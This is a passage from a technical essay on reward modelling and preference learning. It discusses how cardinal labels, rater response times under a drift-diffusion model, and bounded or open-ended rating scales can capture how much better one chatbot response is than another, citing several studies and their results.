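| Pairs that differ mainly in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ mainly in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
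| Arena-Hard win rate | 3.8% | 5.9% |

CDPO does better where raters or Claude judge the stakes to be higher and worse on style, as intended. But both models agree with raters barely more than half the time, and both win very few comparisons against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard. They differ by about ten wins on that benchmark's 500 questions.

The results also depend heavily on the strength of DPO's penalty for moving away from the starting model, which is 0.1 in the table. At 0.01, CDPO's lead on the measure weighted by amounts grows from 4 to 28 points. At 0.25, both methods agree with raters on only 34% of pairs, well below chance. CDPO never does worse than DPO on the first three measures, but the size of its advantage is very uncertain because the results vary so much with the penalty.

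Of these labels, the amount a rater would pay measures stakes most directly, but it covers only the stakes that the rater notices and cares about. A rater who overlooks the dangerous chicken temperature will pay nothing to correct it. And a rater who would pay to avoid food poisoning may not count the harm that an answer about weapons could do to other people.

### Why quick choices reveal strong preferences

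Response times take almost no effort to record. Psychologists often explain them with the drift-diffusion model, in which a rater accumulates noisy evidence about which response is better and chooses when the evidence reaches one of two boundaries, one for each response. The evidence drifts towards the better response at a speed proportional to the difference in quality, so when the difference is large, the rater chooses quickly and almost always picks the better response.

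*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) explains that choices in this model follow the Bradley–Terry formula. If a decision on a tied pair takes one unit of time on average, a decision at a true gap of Δ logits takes an average of tanh(Δ/2)/(Δ/2) units.

| True gap (logits) | Preference probability | Average decision time | Labels for a standard error of one logit, choices only | The same, with times |
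|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.76 | 10 | 5 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.48 | 57 | 8 |
| 8 | 0.99966 | 0.25 | 2,983 | 16 |

When the reward gap between two responses widens from 4 to 8 logits, the preference probability rises by less than two percentage points, but the average decision time halves. Decision times add the most information for lopsided pairs and none for tied ones.

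The last column follows from a result in Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), *Preference Learning with Response Time*. They prove that, for a linear reward, the variance of the estimate grows exponentially with the size of the reward when a developer uses only choices, but linearly when the developer also uses response times.

If a choice of A counts as 1 and a choice of B as −1, the true gap is proportional to the average choice divided by the average time. Their loss therefore trains the reward model so that its gap multiplied by the expected time matches the average choice. An added correction makes the result less sensitive to errors in the expected time.

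In experiments, the new loss produced smaller errors than the ordinary one for linear rewards, small neural networks and a dataset of about 500,000 generated images. However, the researchers simulated all the response times with the same drift-diffusion model that the method assumes, so the results confirm the mathematics but don't show that people's response times follow that model.

### When raters want different things

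Response times may also help when raters disagree about which response is better. Suppose that 70% of raters prefer A by 1 logit and 30% prefer B by 8. A would get 51% of the votes, so a Bradley–Terry model that learns only from choices would put A ahead by about 0.05 logits. But the raters' true gaps average 1.7 logits in favour of B.

Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that response times can recover this average even if each rater is anonymous and makes only one choice. They weight each choice by a function of its response time, so that quick choices usually count for more. They test the method on simulated data and on people's choices between smaller payments now and larger ones later. The method does about as well as a version given the amount of evidence raters required, while the estimate from choices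 alone stays wrong no matter how much data they use.

The proof assumes that all raters wait for the same amount of evidence. Echenique and colleagues discuss adjustments for when raters differ. Averaging also treats a logit as equally important to every rater, which is both a moral and a statistical assumption.

### Response times from real raters

The evidence from people is thin and mixed. In *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning* (2025), Jiang, Liu and colleagues had 30 people choose between mobile phone contracts while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Models that also used response times and the attention given to each feature matched people's preferences better. This result may not carry over to chatbot responses, which can run to several pages, because a phone contract is a short list of features.

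*ResponseRank* tested response times on real comparisons of chatbot responses from MultiPref. Because some raters are faster than others, the method compares times only within one rater's work and, in this test, only between texts of similar length. It uses the order of the times, not their size, and trains the reward model to give quicker choices larger reward gaps. In simulations, it matched the ordinary Bradley–Terry model with 61% to 83% of the data. On MultiPref, response times performed poorly, and worse than raters' statements of how strong their preferences were.

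MultiPref's recorded times probably also include the work of grading the preference, assessing several aspects of each response and justifying the answers. Differences in reading time add more noise. If a decision takes 2 seconds at a gap of 4 logits and 1 second at 8, but reading time has a standard deviation of 20 seconds, telling the two averages apart with reasonable confidence would require about 3,200 judgments of each pair. Response times would then lose their advantage over choices. Software that showed the responses first and started timing only when the rater asked to choose might reduce the noise, but many raters would already have decided by then.

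Response times measure the true gap between two responses, so they don't solve the problem of stakes. Raters choose quickly when one response has a glaring spelling mistake and slowly when it has a subtle medical error, even though the medical error matters more. High stakes could also make the estimates worse. If raters wait for twice as much evidence before judging medical answers, and the developer doesn't adjust for this, dividing the average choice by the average time gives half the correct gap.

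To test whether a model has learned gap sizes, *ResponseRank* also proposes calculating the correlation between the absolute sizes of the true gaps and the fitted ones. This measure ignores the overall scale and the direction of each preference, so it complements accuracy. It requires known true gaps, which in practice limits it to simulations.

### Ratings of single responses

Raters can also score each response separately, and the difference between two scores then shows how much better one response is. Unlike comparisons, ratings can place responses to different prompts on one scale. Their main weakness is that most scales have a top and a bottom, which limits how large a gap they can record.

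In *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, the reward model predicts a probability for each possible rating of a response. Training raises the probability that the preferred response rates higher than the rejected one. Labels of "good", "normal" or "bad" confine each response's rating to part of the scale. Without those labels, the loss is the same whether the model is certain the ratings are 9 and 1 or certain they are 6 and 5, because the preferred response is certain to rate higher in both cases.

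Adding the labels changed accuracy only slightly. Average accuracy over three benchmarks rose by 0.3 to 1.0 percentage points, depending on model size, while accuracy on RewardBench fell by 0.2 to 2.4 points. A three-level scale can separate a dangerous answer from a harmless one with a spelling mistake, but an unhelpful answer and a deadly one may both be labeled "bad".

Ratings can also cluster at the top of the scale. When Tsai and colleagues varied the minimum rating margin, the chosen responses always averaged close to GPT-4o's top rating of 6, which left almost no room to rate one much higher than another.

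*Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (Mohsin, Umer and Fox, 2026) uses finer scores for solutions to mathematical problems, with a language model scoring each solution from 0 to 1. Of two solutions with wrong answers, a sound one with a small arithmetic slip might get 0.5 and a fundamentally flawed one 0.2. Training on pairs built from these scores raised the share of problems on which the model chose the best solution strategy. Across seven base models, that share was 35% to 46% before training and 68% to 78% after.

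Mohsin and colleagues treat the difference between two scores as a true gap in logits. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, no gap can exceed 1 logit, and even a perfect solution would beat a worthless one only 73% of the time. They prove that DPO recovers the score differences, but only if the labels follow those probabilities. In their training pairs, however, the higher-scoring solution always wins, and with such labels the ordinary DPO loss has no finite minimizer.

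A limit of 1 logit caps the ratio between large and small gaps. If a misspelt word lowers the score by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, no failure can count for more than 20 misspelt words. A weaker penalty for leaving the starting model can make any gap count for more, but it doesn't change the ratio between gaps.

Open-ended scales avoid this limit. For part of CardinalPrefs, raters gave a reference improvement a value of 1 and valued other improvements as multiples of it. A rater could then value correcting an unsafe cooking temperature 500 times as much as correcting a misspelled word.
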